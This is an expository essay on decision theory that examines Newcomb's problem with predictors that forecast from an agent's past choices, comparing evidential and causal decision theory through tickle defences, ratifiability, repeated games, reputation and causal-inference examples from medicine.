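The agent doesn't need to know the rule for filling the box. If the predictor tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the majority of past choices or the most recent one, the agent may be unsure whether the box is full, but its choice gives it no information about the coin. Random clerical errors don't restore the correlation between the choice and the forecast.

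When an agent remembers only part of the record, its choice can still be evidence about the forecast. Suppose the predictor used the majority of three past choices and the agent remembers two of them. If those two were the same, they determine the forecast, and the agent two-boxes. If they were different, the forgotten choice determines the forecast. The agent's probability that this choice was one-boxing is 3/5 if it one-boxes now and 2/5 if it two-boxes. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes.

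Information the predictor uses besides the record can have the same effect. Suppose the agent knows that its record is evenly split, and the predictor broke the tie by asking a psychologist who had interviewed the agent. If the psychologist is right 55% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing is worth $550,000 and two-boxing $451,000. Telling the agent what the psychologist said would remove the correlation again. Data about other people could have a similar effect if the agent hasn't seen the data and takes its own choice as a clue to what people like it do.

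### Would the agent pay not to look?

EDT can recommend paying to avoid information in Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $1. An EDT agent knows that if it saw the contents, it would two-box whatever they were, and that a reliable predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. If it pays, it will one-box and probably find a million. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the EDT agent pays even when the price is £100,000.

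David Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but don't think this case is the best evidence for it, since the agent pays to prevent a later choice that it already regards as a mistake. Arif Ahmed would reserve the charge for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, and EDT doesn't recommend that.

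Whether an EDT agent should pay to avoid seeing its record is less clear. Today's decision about whether to look can't change a forecast made from past choices. Suppose the record contains one choice. If the agent thinks that two-boxing after reading the record is as strong a sign of past two-boxing as any other two-boxing, it would pay up to about $332,333 to stay ignorant. But it knows that it would two-box after reading any record, so doing so would be weak evidence of its old habits.

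### The tickle defence

Philosophers had already used screening off to defend EDT in cases like the smoking lesion, in an argument called the tickle defence. An EDT agent that notices its desire to smoke, or "tickle", already has the evidence that smoking would provide, so it can smoke without learning anything worse about its health.

The known record plays the same part as the tickle, but at a different point between the choice and the outcome:

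- choice ← desire ← lesion → cancer
- choice ← propensity → record → forecast

In the smoking lesion problem, once an agent notices its desire to smoke, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether it has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has read the record of its past choices would learn nothing more about the forecast by learning its own propensity. It can therefore two-box without introspecting, even if it remains very unsure of that propensity.

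*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem, where neither choice need come with a particular feeling. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires would then learn nothing more about the common cause by acting. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle".

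If Eells is right, an EDT agent might two-box even when its record is hidden. Suppose introspection tells the agent its exact propensity *t*. With one recorded choice, the probability of a full box is then *t* whichever act it chooses, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A vague feeling of leaning towards one box won't make the agent two-box, though. If it estimates its propensity at one half, with a standard deviation of even two percentage points, its choice is still correlated enough with the box's contents for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

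In Newcomb's problem, the defence is also useful only to people who want EDT to recommend two-boxing. Ahmed defends EDT and accepts one-boxing, so he doesn't need it there, though it could still help him with the smoking lesion.

Lewis objected that a decision theory should also give good advice to people who can't tell how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is similarly demanding, since an agent needs credences about what causes what, and that it is fair to compare the two theories for agents who can use them. Lewis's objection doesn't apply to an agent reading a complete record, because that agent needs no insight into its desires.

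The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised a harder problem by asking how the agent would arrive at a metatickle. In his model, the agent keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently looks better, and as it grows more certain what it will do, its choice becomes weaker evidence about the box. An undecided agent leans towards one-boxing because the correlation is still strong. When it is nearly sure that it will one-box, the correlation becomes so weak that two-boxing looks better, and it starts to lean towards two-boxing. It gets stuck where the two acts look equally good. In Jeffrey's urn model, this happens when it is about 99.9% sure that it will one-box.

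Huttegger thinks the agent has no good reason to stop deliberating when the two acts are equally good. If its choice is still evidence about the box, it may have more to learn about its own inclinations. His model therefore lets the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing keep converging even then, and deliberation ends in two-boxing.

He also accepts that the probabilities may never converge if the agent believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how it decides. An agent with a hidden record could reasonably believe this, because its old choices might show an impulsiveness that it can't detect by introspection. One-boxing would then still be evidence that the box is full.

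Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, objects that making the acts independent of the state of the world isn't enough. He imagines sitting in a cinema, wanting popcorn but nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal advertisement flashes on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go for popcorn only if the advertisement influences him. Going would therefore be good evidence that popcorn is available, so EDT favours going. As he becomes more confident that he will go, he also becomes more confident that there is popcorn. By the time the correlation disappears, his deliberation has convinced him that there is popcorn, whereas CDT would have recommended staying in his seat.

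This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is better at any fixed probability that the box is full. But Sobel notes that the cinema manager could instead be a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only when he expects a sale. If the manager based his prediction only on Sobel's past choices, and Sobel knew those choices, the probability of popcorn would stay the same however strongly Sobel leaned towards going. EDT and CDT would then agree in this case too.

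### Ratifying a choice

Jeffrey proposed to change EDT's rule instead of relying on what the agent learns by introspection. His rule was to choose a ratifiable act, which Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes informally as one that is optimal if chosen. To test an act, the agent supposes it has made a final decision to perform it, then asks whether carrying out that decision would be at least as good as doing something else.

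If the decision of the agent with one forgotten choice is evidence about that choice, but any slip between deciding and acting is not, then the decision now screens off the act from the forgotten choice. Given a decision to one-box, the box is 2/3 likely to be full. One-boxing is then worth $666,667 and two-boxing $667,667, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Given a decision to two-box, two-boxing is worth $334,333 and one-boxing $333,333, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

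The assumption about slips is a weak point. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner's act is then evidence about the other prisoner even after he has decided what to do, and under Jeffrey's rule he should not confess, which Jeffrey thought was wrong. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up ratifiability as a general solution. Isaacs and Levinstein add that a ratifiability requirement sometimes rules out every option.

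Sobel finds van Fraassen's case implausible because accidents such as a stroke would have to happen to both prisoners or to neither. Matching slips are much more plausible with a record-based predictor. The record lists what the agent did, including any time it decided to take both boxes but took one out of habit. If the agent slips in the same way today, that is evidence that it slipped before and that the box is full. Two-boxing could therefore fail to be ratifiable when the record is hidden. An agent who has read the record already knows what it did in the past, so a slip today would give it no new evidence about the box, and two-boxing is again the only ratifiable act.

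## Repeated play, where today's choice enters tomorrow's record

In a single game, the agent can't change a forecast made from its past choices. If the agent will play again, today's choice becomes one of those past choices and can change what goes into the next box. This is ordinary causation, so a CDT agent takes it into account too.

The simplest case is a predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing today costs the agent the $1,000 in the transparent box and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's opaque box. The million will be there whether the agent then takes one box or two, so it needn't decide yet what to do next time. The value of that million today depends on the agent's *discount factor* δ, which is how much it values a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. The factor can also include the chance that the game ends first. One-boxing is better when

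δ × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

so δ must exceed 0.001. An agent that doesn't mind waiting will one-box even if there is only a 1% chance of another round.

Other predictors respond less sharply to a single choice. Suppose one-boxing today, rather than two-boxing, raises the probability of a full box next round by Δ. If only the next round matters, a CDT agent one-boxes when δ × Δ is more than 0.001. An EDT agent in a single game has the same threshold, but it applies to the evidence the choice gives about the current box rather than to the choice's effect on the next one.

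### What one entry in a long record is worth

Suppose the predictor uses the rule of succession and fills the box at random with the probability it calculates. After *k* one-boxings in *n* choices, the box is full with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The probability for the next round is (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if the agent one-boxes now and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if it two-boxes. The difference is 1/(*n* + 3), which is a third for an empty record and one percentage point after 97 choices. If the agent counted only this round and the next, and weighted them equally, it would be indifferent after 997 choices and would two-box after 998.

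The EDT agent that had forgotten its recorded choice reached the same threshold because both calculations use the same exchangeable model. In that model, it doesn't matter whether the unknown choice comes before or after the known ones.

But a choice stays in the record after the next round. In the *j*th round from now, today's one-boxing still raises the probability of a full box by 1/(*n* + *j* + 2). The payoffs add up across rounds, so without discounting the agent should one-box if

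1/(*n* + 3) + 1/(*n* + 4) + … + 1/(*n* + *m* + 2) > 0.001,

where *m* is the number of rounds still to come. With 10,000 choices already in the record, eleven more rounds are enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed last round would keep one-boxing until its record was nearly 99,000 choices long. If it considered only the next round, it would stop at 987.

A predictor that fills the box whenever the forecast is above one half is easier to exploit, because a single choice matters only if it can tip the majority. An agent with 60 one-boxings and 40 two-boxings can take both boxes twenty times in a row and find the million every time, but the next box would be empty. The agent does better by stopping when one-boxings lead by one, then alternating between taking one box and both. It earns $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 in turn, while the predictor forecasts one-boxing every time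 and is right half the time. A predictor that looked for patterns would soon detect the alternation.

### Reputation

A predictor that expects the agent to repeat their last choice plays much like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Lewis showed that one-boxing corresponds to cooperating, and Roy Sorensen later discussed the iterated versions of the two problems together in a 1985 paper.

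Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses the correspondence between the two problems to explain why people disagree about whether to take one box or both. He argues that two-boxing is right in a single game and one-boxing is right in a game repeated indefinitely. Nozick's description fits either game, so each answer seems plausible to someone who has the matching game in mind.

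This may explain some people's intuitions. But in Nozick's later wording, the being's earlier forecasts about the agent concern other situations, and nothing suggests that there will be another round. Schmidt-Petri's argument also treats the predictor as a second player with its own payoffs, who behaves like the agent because the game is symmetrical, whereas a predictor that forecasts from past choices needs no payoffs. If it simply predicts that the agent will repeat the previous choice, one-boxing is the better choice in every round except the last, even when the number of rounds is known.

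Schwarz has questioned whether a repeated game of this kind is made up of prisoner's dilemmas. In his example with monetary payoffs, a player facing tit-for-tat gets $1,005 by cooperating until the last round and $510 by always defecting. If the player wants to maximize the total, cooperating can be the best choice, so the player wasn't in a true prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, Lewis's definition of Newcomb's problem requires that the agent's act have no effect on whether the million arrives. Before the last round, the act does affect whether a later million arrives, so two-boxers can recommend one-boxing there without changing their view of Newcomb's problem.

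The predictor might also consider what type of agent it is facing. In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents, each of whom can see the player's past actions. They proved that if the opponents assign even a small probability to the player being a type that always takes a certain action, the player can secure nearly as much as it would by openly committing to that action.

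Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1% that the agent is a habitual one-boxer, who always one-boxes, and it fills the opaque box when it thinks one-boxing is more likely than not. Whenever the box is empty, the predictor had given one-boxing a probability of at most one half. If the agent one-boxes anyway, Bayes' theorem divides the probability of the habitual type by that figure, so it at least doubles. Six doublings bring it from 1% to 64%, after which the predictor must expect one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes will therefore find at most six empty boxes, whatever the predictor believes about the other types, and will give up at most $6,000 to establish its reputation. Even if the predictor had started at one in a million, the agent would find at most nineteen empty boxes.

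A single two-boxing ends this reputation because it proves that the agent doesn't always one-box, and no number of later one-boxings can restore it. Under the rule of succession, a single two-boxing after a long record of one-boxing would hardly change the forecast.

Reputation probably explains much of how people cope with everyday versions of Newcomb's problem. Friends and employers decide how far to trust someone partly from past behaviour, and people usually benefit from keeping that trust. People may have acquired a sense of honour through repeated dealings in small groups, which leads them to behave honourably even towards strangers they'll never meet again. But strangers also judge one another by facial expression and tone of voice, which can reveal information about someone who has no record. Since they may never meet again, reputation can't give a CDT agent a reason to be trustworthy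 in such an encounter.

### A game with two rounds

With a fixed number of rounds, a CDT agent can benefit from a record of one-boxing and then take both boxes in the last round. Suppose the opaque box in round one holds an amount *c* that the agent can't affect. In round two, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the agent one-boxed in round one and leaves it empty otherwise.

| Round one | Round two | Total |
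|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Two-boxing | *c* + $1,001,000 |
| One-boxing | One-boxing | *c* + $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | *c* + $2,000 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | *c* + $1,000 |

A CDT agent can work backwards from round two, where there are no more forecasts to influence and two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever happened before. In round one, one-boxing costs $1,000 but brings $1,000,000 in round two. So the agent one-boxes and then two-boxes, which earns the highest total in the table. An EDT agent that remembers round one does the same, because in round two it already knows the only choice in the record.

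*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) applies backward reasoning to another two-stage case, in which the agent faces a Newcomb problem and then bets on whether the prediction was accurate. The agent trusts the predictor, so it expects to bet on accuracy. If it is also confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, it can expect $125 in total from one-boxing and only $25 from two-boxing. A later stage can therefore give a CDT agent a reason to one-box even when the first-stage prediction is fixed.

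In the two-round game, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to repeat its first choice. Over a hundred rounds, its overall accuracy would be much higher. The agent, which follows CDT, one-boxes 99 times and two-boxes in the last round. Leaving aside the first round, the predictor is right in 98 of its 99 forecasts, almost exactly the 99% accuracy in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. But the predictor's only error comes in the last round, the only one where the agent faces Newcomb's problem with nothing further at stake, so the 99% is a very poor guide to the predictor's accuracy in a single game.

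Before the last round, this agent's record is identical to that of a habitual one-boxer, so no rule that uses only those choices can distinguish the two. To forecast the last choice, a predictor would have to be a modelling predictor, which knows that the agent wants money and knows when the game ends, and works out what such an agent would do.

There is an exception if the record includes earlier games. If a series of two-round games all went "one box, then both", a predictor could learn that pattern without understanding why it occurs. But then the last round of each game would affect the forecasts in the next game, giving the agent a causal reason to one-box in the last round too.

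A modelling predictor can leave the agent much poorer. If it foresees that the agent will two-box in round two whatever happens in round one, it leaves the opaque box empty in round two. One-boxing in round one then doesn't help the agent later, so the agent two-boxes twice and gets *c* + $2,000. With a known number of rounds, the same reasoning applies to every round, working back from the last. The agent would rather face the cruder predictor, which it can deceive in the last round.

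### Forgetting which round it is

Now suppose the agent forgets round one before round two begins, and the two rounds look the same. The agent can't see the record either, because it could recognize round one by the empty record. The predictor still fills round two's box according to the agent's choice in round one.

The agent has the same information in both rounds, so unless it chooses at random, it will choose the same way twice. It can no longer one-box in the first round and two-box in the second, and the only possible totals are *c* + $1,000,000 and *c* + $2,000.

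Even a CDT agent one-boxes in this game. Suppose it thinks the two rounds equally likely. In round one, one-boxing would cost $1,000 and cause the million to be in the second box, for a net gain of $999,000. In round two, one-boxing would simply lose $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000.

The agent one-boxes if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to being in round one. In a longer game of the same kind, it one-boxes if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to another round following this one. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to its own place in time, but this threshold is so low that the disagreement hardly matters here.

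The CDT calculation doesn't assume that the two choices will match. If this is round one, the second box will be full whatever the agent chooses in round two. If this is round two, the contents are already fixed, and CDT ignores today's choice as evidence about the earlier one. An EDT agent counts that evidence and so compares the totals for the whole game, which differ by $998,000. An FDT agent makes the same comparison, because both choices come from the same function on the same input.

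Choosing at random doesn't help. An agent that one-boxes with probability *p* in each round expects *c* + $1,000,000 × *p* + $2,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 1.

Bostrom describes a case where CDT gives no stable advice because the agent's uncertainty about its situation depends on what it expects to choose. The agent doesn't know whether the predictor has already filled the box or will wait and observe the choice. If the agent expects to two-box, it has reason to think the predictor will wait, so its choice will affect the contents and it should one-box. If it expects to one-box, it should think the contents are already fixed, so it should two-box. The forgetful agent in this game avoids the loop because what it expects to choose gives it no evidence about which round it is in.

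### "You may be the simulation"

Some defenders of one-boxing make a similar argument about a single game in which the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent facing the boxes. The agent can't tell whether it is the person or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice will cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so one-boxing has a causal benefit. The simulation plays the same role here as round one does in the game with forgetting.

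In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says he has heard this reply from many functional decision theorists, and gives two objections. The first is that he knows he is not the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. The second is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent, so if he were the simulation, he would care about what happened to the simulation and have no reason to enrich the person outside.

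The first objection depends on the stipulation that the simulation isn't conscious, but a defender of the argument can't just assume the opposite, since a predictor might forecast well without creating anyone conscious. An FDT agent could answer that an accurate simulation would also say "I am conscious" and then two-box for the same reason, leaving the real box empty. That is a reason to think the forecast follows the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the agent might be the simulation, which a CDT agent would need to believe before it one-boxed.

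We can answer the second objection by changing what the agent wants. If the person and the simulation both want money to go to the same charity, it doesn't matter which of them is choosing. But this makes the argument depend on the agent's goals, and Newcomb's problem is supposed to work for a selfish agent as well.

Neither objection applies to an agent that has forgotten which round it is in, because the chooser in round one was conscious and is the same person who collects the second box. However, this case depends on the forgetting. A record-based predictor forecasts by counting or comparing old choices, so there is no simulation that the agent might be. The only other position the agent could be in is that of its earlier self making a recorded choice, and it can rule that out if it remembers that choice or knows this is the last round.

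What each chooser sees matters in simulation cases too. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), a predictor who almost never errs has simulated an agent choosing between two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a deadly bomb if the predictor expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can see the bomb. MacAskill says functional decision theory still tells the agent to take the left-hand box, because an agent that takes it will almost certainly have found it empty.

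A reader commenting on the critique points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. Suppose it saw an empty left-hand box and chose it. An agent who sees a bomb then knows that it isn't the simulation and that the predictor has made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, so it should take the right-hand box. Similarly, if the forgetful agent saw one choice in the record, it would know that it was in round two and, under CDT, would take both boxes.

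### The right act and the right sort of person

MacAskill thinks CDT can explain the appeal of one-boxing without recommending it in a single game. He proposes applying expected utility theory to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and sets of rules. The right act or character is the one with the best expected effects. He calls the causal version of this theory *global CDT*.

MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The cooperative person does better if there will be more dilemmas, if past cooperation brings new opportunities to cooperate, or if other people can tell what someone is like. MacAskill says that cooperating in such a case is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

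Global CDT's advice for the two-round game depends on the predictor. If the predictor only repeats the last choice, the best disposition is to one-box in round one and two-box in round two. These are also the right acts, so evaluating characters adds nothing. A modelling predictor would leave the second box empty for an agent with that disposition but fill it for one settled on one-boxing in both rounds. Being settled on one-boxing is worth *c* + $1,000,000 instead of *c* + $2,000, although the right act in round two is still to take both boxes.

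An agent can't follow both evaluations in that last round, because an agent that reliably performs the right act isn't the right sort of person, and the predictor will have detected that. Yudkowsky and Soares would see this as a reason to judge the act by the decision procedure that produces it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they need an argument for equating beneficial dispositions with rational acts. He gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay $100. It is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks paying may still be the rational act once the threat has been made.

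A disposition to one-box can also be valuable when the predictor doesn't model the agent, if people can't fine-tune their habits. Someone who becomes a reliable one-boxer may find it hard to stop in the last round. The habit then costs $1,000, far less than it earned in earlier rounds. But like a binding promise, it has to form while the predictor is still adding to the record.

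## Exchangeable observations and the effect of acting

An agent that has played many rounds knows what it chose and how much it won each time. If one-boxing has paid more on average than two-boxing, the agent may infer that one-boxing will pay more today. People learn much about the consequences of their actions this way. But the inference is sound only if today's choice and outcome are exchangeable with the earlier ones, and that depends partly on why the agent is making the choice.

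### A drug that looks harmful

A medical example is easier to start with than Newcomb's problem, because hardly anyone disputes the right answer. Half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctors have given a drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. With 1,000 patients of each type, the results are:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
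|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

The drug lowers the death rate for both types of patient, but the treated patients died more than twice as often as the untreated ones because most of them were already severely ill. Severity is a confounder because it affected both the doctors' decisions and the patients' chances of survival.

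To estimate what the drug does, we can work out the death rate if every patient received it and the death rate if nobody did. Half the patients are severe in both cases, so the adjusted rates are

- with the drug, ½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%;
- without it, ½ × 60% + ½ × 10% = 35%.

This adjustment assumes that only severity influenced both treatment and survival. If the doctors also favoured younger patients, we would have to divide the table by age as well.

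### Two meanings of "exchangeable"

Statisticians use the word "exchangeable" for two different properties, and the hospital's data have only one of them.

If the patients arrived in no particular order, they form an exchangeable sequence, as an agent's choices can. Each item in the sequence is one patient's severity, treatment and outcome.

The treated and untreated groups are not exchangeable in the causal sense that Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced into epidemiology in 1986. Roughly, two groups are exchangeable if swapping their treatments would also have swapped their results. With the drug, 40 of the untreated group's 100 severe patients and 45 of its 900 mild patients would have died, a death rate of 8.5%, compared with 36.5% in the group that did receive it. Without it, 55% of the treated group would have died, compared with 15% of the group that actually went without.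 A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups tend to be equally ill.

Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick connected exchangeability to the effect of acting in 1981 by asking which past cases a new case is exchangeable with. They attached the same table of numbers to two stories, so a reader can't work out from the numbers alone which story is true. In one, doctors treat men and women at different rates, and the separate figures for men and women are the right guide to treating the next patient. In the other, a farmer chooses between two varieties of plant, and the variety affects how tall the plants grow. The combined figures are the right guide in this case because the farmer can't choose the height separately.

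The same problem arises when an agent learns from a long series of decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several decision processes can fit the same observed data but differ in what the agent should do.

### Why the agent is acting

Suppose a hospital clerk hears that a doctor, working in the usual way, has prescribed the drug to a new patient. The prescription is evidence that the patient is severely ill. The new case is exchangeable with the old ones, so the clerk should put the patient's risk of death at the raw frequency, 36.5%.

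Now suppose a doctor has to treat a patient without finding out how severe the disease is, so she decides by tossing a coin. Her prescription isn't evidence about the patient. The risk is 22.5% if she prescribes the drug and 35% if she doesn't. The patient may be typical, but the pair of her act and its outcome isn't exchangeable with the old pairs, because the old prescriptions depended on severity and hers doesn't.

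Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT rests on this distinction. Supposing that an event *E* happens is different from supposing *I*, an action to bring *E* about. In the hospital, *E* is the patient receiving the drug and *I* is the doctor deciding to give it regardless of severity. The ordinary conditional probability of death is 36.5% given *E* and 22.5% given *I*. An EDT agent that conditions on *I* therefore reaches the same answer as a CDT agent, without changing its formula.

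On this view, the two sides disagree less about how to calculate expected value than about whether the agent may regard its own act as an intervention, something that acts on a system from outside. Hitchcock (2016) extended the proposal to odder problems, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equation models, which write each variable as a function of its causes plus some noise, as a common foundation for EDT and CDT. It describes the potential of these models in decision theory as apparently unexplored, although Glymour and Meek had applied closely related graphs more than thirty years earlier.

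A doctor may not know whether her act counts as an intervention. She may think she is choosing arbitrarily while actually responding to the patient's colour or breathing. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *w* that her choice follows the old pattern, and that otherwise it has nothing to do with severity and is equally likely to go either way. For an EDT doctor, the probability of death is

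- 0.365*w* + 0.225(1 − *w*) if she prescribes the drug;
- 0.15*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*) if she doesn't.

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.37. Above that, she withholds a drug that helps every type of patient, while a CDT doctor would prescribe it at any value of *w*. The EDT doctor could avoid this by noticing which way she is leaning before she decides, as in the tickle defence. If she can't, this is a real disadvantage of EDT.

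An agent that faces Newcomb's problem without seeing the record of its past choices is in a similar position. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full if the choice comes from the agent's old habits, but much weaker evidence if the agent has just changed its decision procedure.

### The dispute over reference classes

Critics of EDT often use medical cases like this one to argue that it gives bad advice. In 2013 the issue led to a long online argument about what EDT recommends.

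One writer blamed careless statistics instead of EDT. Rich people throw away more expensive things than poor people do, but someone who throws away a good television to get evidence of being rich learns nothing about their bank balance. The writer argued that a naive EDT agent wrongly treats itself as a random draw from everyone who has performed the act. It should instead take its probabilities from a narrower *reference class* of past cases, limited to sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances. The writer couldn't say what counts as sufficiently similar, and later retracted the argument.

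A reader commenting on *Chocolate ice cream after all* applied similar reasoning to another puzzle. An experimenter gives people one of two sodas at random. One is linked to a $1,000,000 prize and also inclines people to eat chocolate ice cream, so eating chocolate looks like evidence of the prize. But if everyone who uses a certain decision procedure eats chocolate, half of them will have drunk each soda. Within this group, the choice carries no information about the prize, so the procedure loses its reason to recommend chocolate.

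A researcher in causal inference objected to the whole approach with an example from HIV treatment. Patients who receive HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to sicker people. The researcher argued that EDT will advise against the treatment because it relies on the probability of death given HAART, and that a theory that handles the confounder properly is no longer EDT. Telling researchers to measure the confounder doesn't answer the objection, because they often have to work with the data they have, and causal inference can sometimes find the effect even when an important cause is missing from the data.

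The objector then posed a more exact problem. A trial assigns HAART at random to some of 100 patients at the start (*A*₀). Later, doctors measure the patients' vital signs (*W*) and use them to decide who gets HAART in the second period (*A*₁). Some patients then die (*Y*). A new patient arrives from the same population. Should this patient get HAART in both periods, one or neither?

Comparing the raw death rates won't work, because the doctors chose the second treatment in response to the vital signs. Simply dividing the patients by vital signs won't work either, since the first treatment may have improved them, and that improvement is part of its effect. The standard solution, known as the g-formula, is

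P(*Y* | do(*a*₀, *a*₁)) = Σ P(*w* | *a*₀) · P(*Y* | *a*₀, *w*, *a*₁),

where the sum runs over the possible vital signs *w*. It uses the death rate for each combination of treatments and vital signs, but weights the vital signs by how common they are after the first treatment. The formula can be correct even if the patients' underlying health affects both their vital signs and their survival and nobody has measured it. It does require that, apart from the first treatment and the vital signs, nothing relevant to survival influenced the doctors' second decision.

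Defenders of EDT replied that the agent needs the probability that *this* patient dies if *the agent* gives the drug, given everything it knows, not a frequency in somebody else's data. The agent also knows some biology and how the doctors chose their patients, so it can use the g-formula to calculate its conditional probability, much as it could use Pythagoras's theorem to calculate a distance. The objector answered that this was CDT under another name. No standard definition of EDT mentions causal graphs, and the joint distribution of the four variables in the trial doesn't alone determine the effect of the treatment.

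One defender of EDT replied that an agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses about which causal graph produced the data, update them, and then calculate the probability of death given its own act. This is still ordinary conditional probability. The result can differ from CDT's, because in Newcomb's problem an EDT agent takes into account the correlation between its act and the forecast, which a CDT agent ignores.

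The defenders were right that EDT doesn't have to treat the hospital's raw death rates as forecasts about the agent's own patient. But the objector was right that EDT's answer then depends mostly on causal assumptions that don't come from its formula. The objector also thought standard CDT was inadequate for Newcomb's problem, and wanted to extend it to cover decisions that are linked without one causing the other.

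*Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests a test of whether someone believes the probabilities in a puzzle. Suppose that people who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill, and that you are in the waiting room. Would you bet on being ill at the odds this correlation implies? Many people who recommend going to the doctor would probably refuse the bet, because they don't think the correlation applies to someone with their reasons for going. They may be rejecting the stated probability rather than EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the test is whether someone who has taken only the opaque box, but hasn't opened it, would bet more confidently that it contains the million than if they had taken both boxes.

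### When a symmetry justifies treating an act as an intervention

The phrase "sufficiently similar" needs a more precise replacement, which Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) try to find in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*. They ask when someone who has only watched a system can treat their own future act as an intervention on it. Their running example is an author who has data on other writers' books and wants to know whether a romance or a science fiction novel would sell better.

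They begin with a *decision model*, which assigns each available option a probability distribution over what will happen but assigns no probabilities to the options themselves. The model contains a series of inputs, such as genres, paired with outputs, such as sales. Some pairs come from existing data, and some will result from the author's own choice.

The author could simply look up romance sales in the data if every pair, old or new, followed the same unknown rule for turning inputs into outputs. Johnston and colleagues call this *conditionally independent and identical responses*. It resembles the unknown propensity in de Finetti's theorem, except that the unknown quantity is now a whole response function, which says how likely each output is for each input. They prove that this assumption is equivalent to a symmetry, provided that there are countably many possible inputs, each of which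 keeps recurring, and that later inputs carry no extra information about earlier outputs. The symmetry has two parts, both of which must hold after conditioning on some suitable variable:

- reordering the input–output pairs doesn't change the model;
- an output doesn't depend on the inputs that belong to other pairs.

The suitable variable is necessary because an input can reveal what the person who chose it knew. Suppose one arm of a machine always pays $100 and the other never pays. The first player knows which arm is good, and the second player is guessing. An observer who sees only which arm each player pulls should expect the first player's arm to pay. The two players' choices therefore aren't interchangeable, even though the machine works the same way for both.

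The second part of the symmetry rules out cases like a simple model of inflation. Giving one person $100 makes that person $100 richer, but giving everyone $100 raises prices, so the effect of one payment depends on all the others.

Statisticians can often accept the symmetry in de Finetti's theorem, but the equivalent symmetry for decisions is much harder to accept. Suppose an author has unlimited data on other people's books and has also written 999 books of their own. This second symmetry implies that, with so much data already available, the author's own 999 books should make no difference to the forecast for the next one. That is hard to believe, because an author's earlier sales, from books written under similar conditions, are usually a better guide to their next book than a large amount of data on strangers' sales. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the assumption is usually unreasonable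 for anything less regular than a light switch or a piece of code.

They propose a weaker assumption called *precedent*, which they summarize as "what I can do has been done before, and its consequences observed". If the outcome depends on an observed input *X* and hidden circumstances *E*, precedent requires that every combination of *X* and *E* that the agent's act could produce has positive probability in the existing data. The agent doesn't need to know which past cases had which hidden circumstances.

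Precedent alone does little to justify predicting an action's effect from past outcomes. Doctors in the hospital have already treated some severe and some mild patients and left others of each kind untreated, so a doctor who decides by tossing a coin is doing nothing unprecedented, but the raw death rates would still mislead her. She needs some evidence that, once she knows *X*, the hidden circumstances make no further difference to the outcome.

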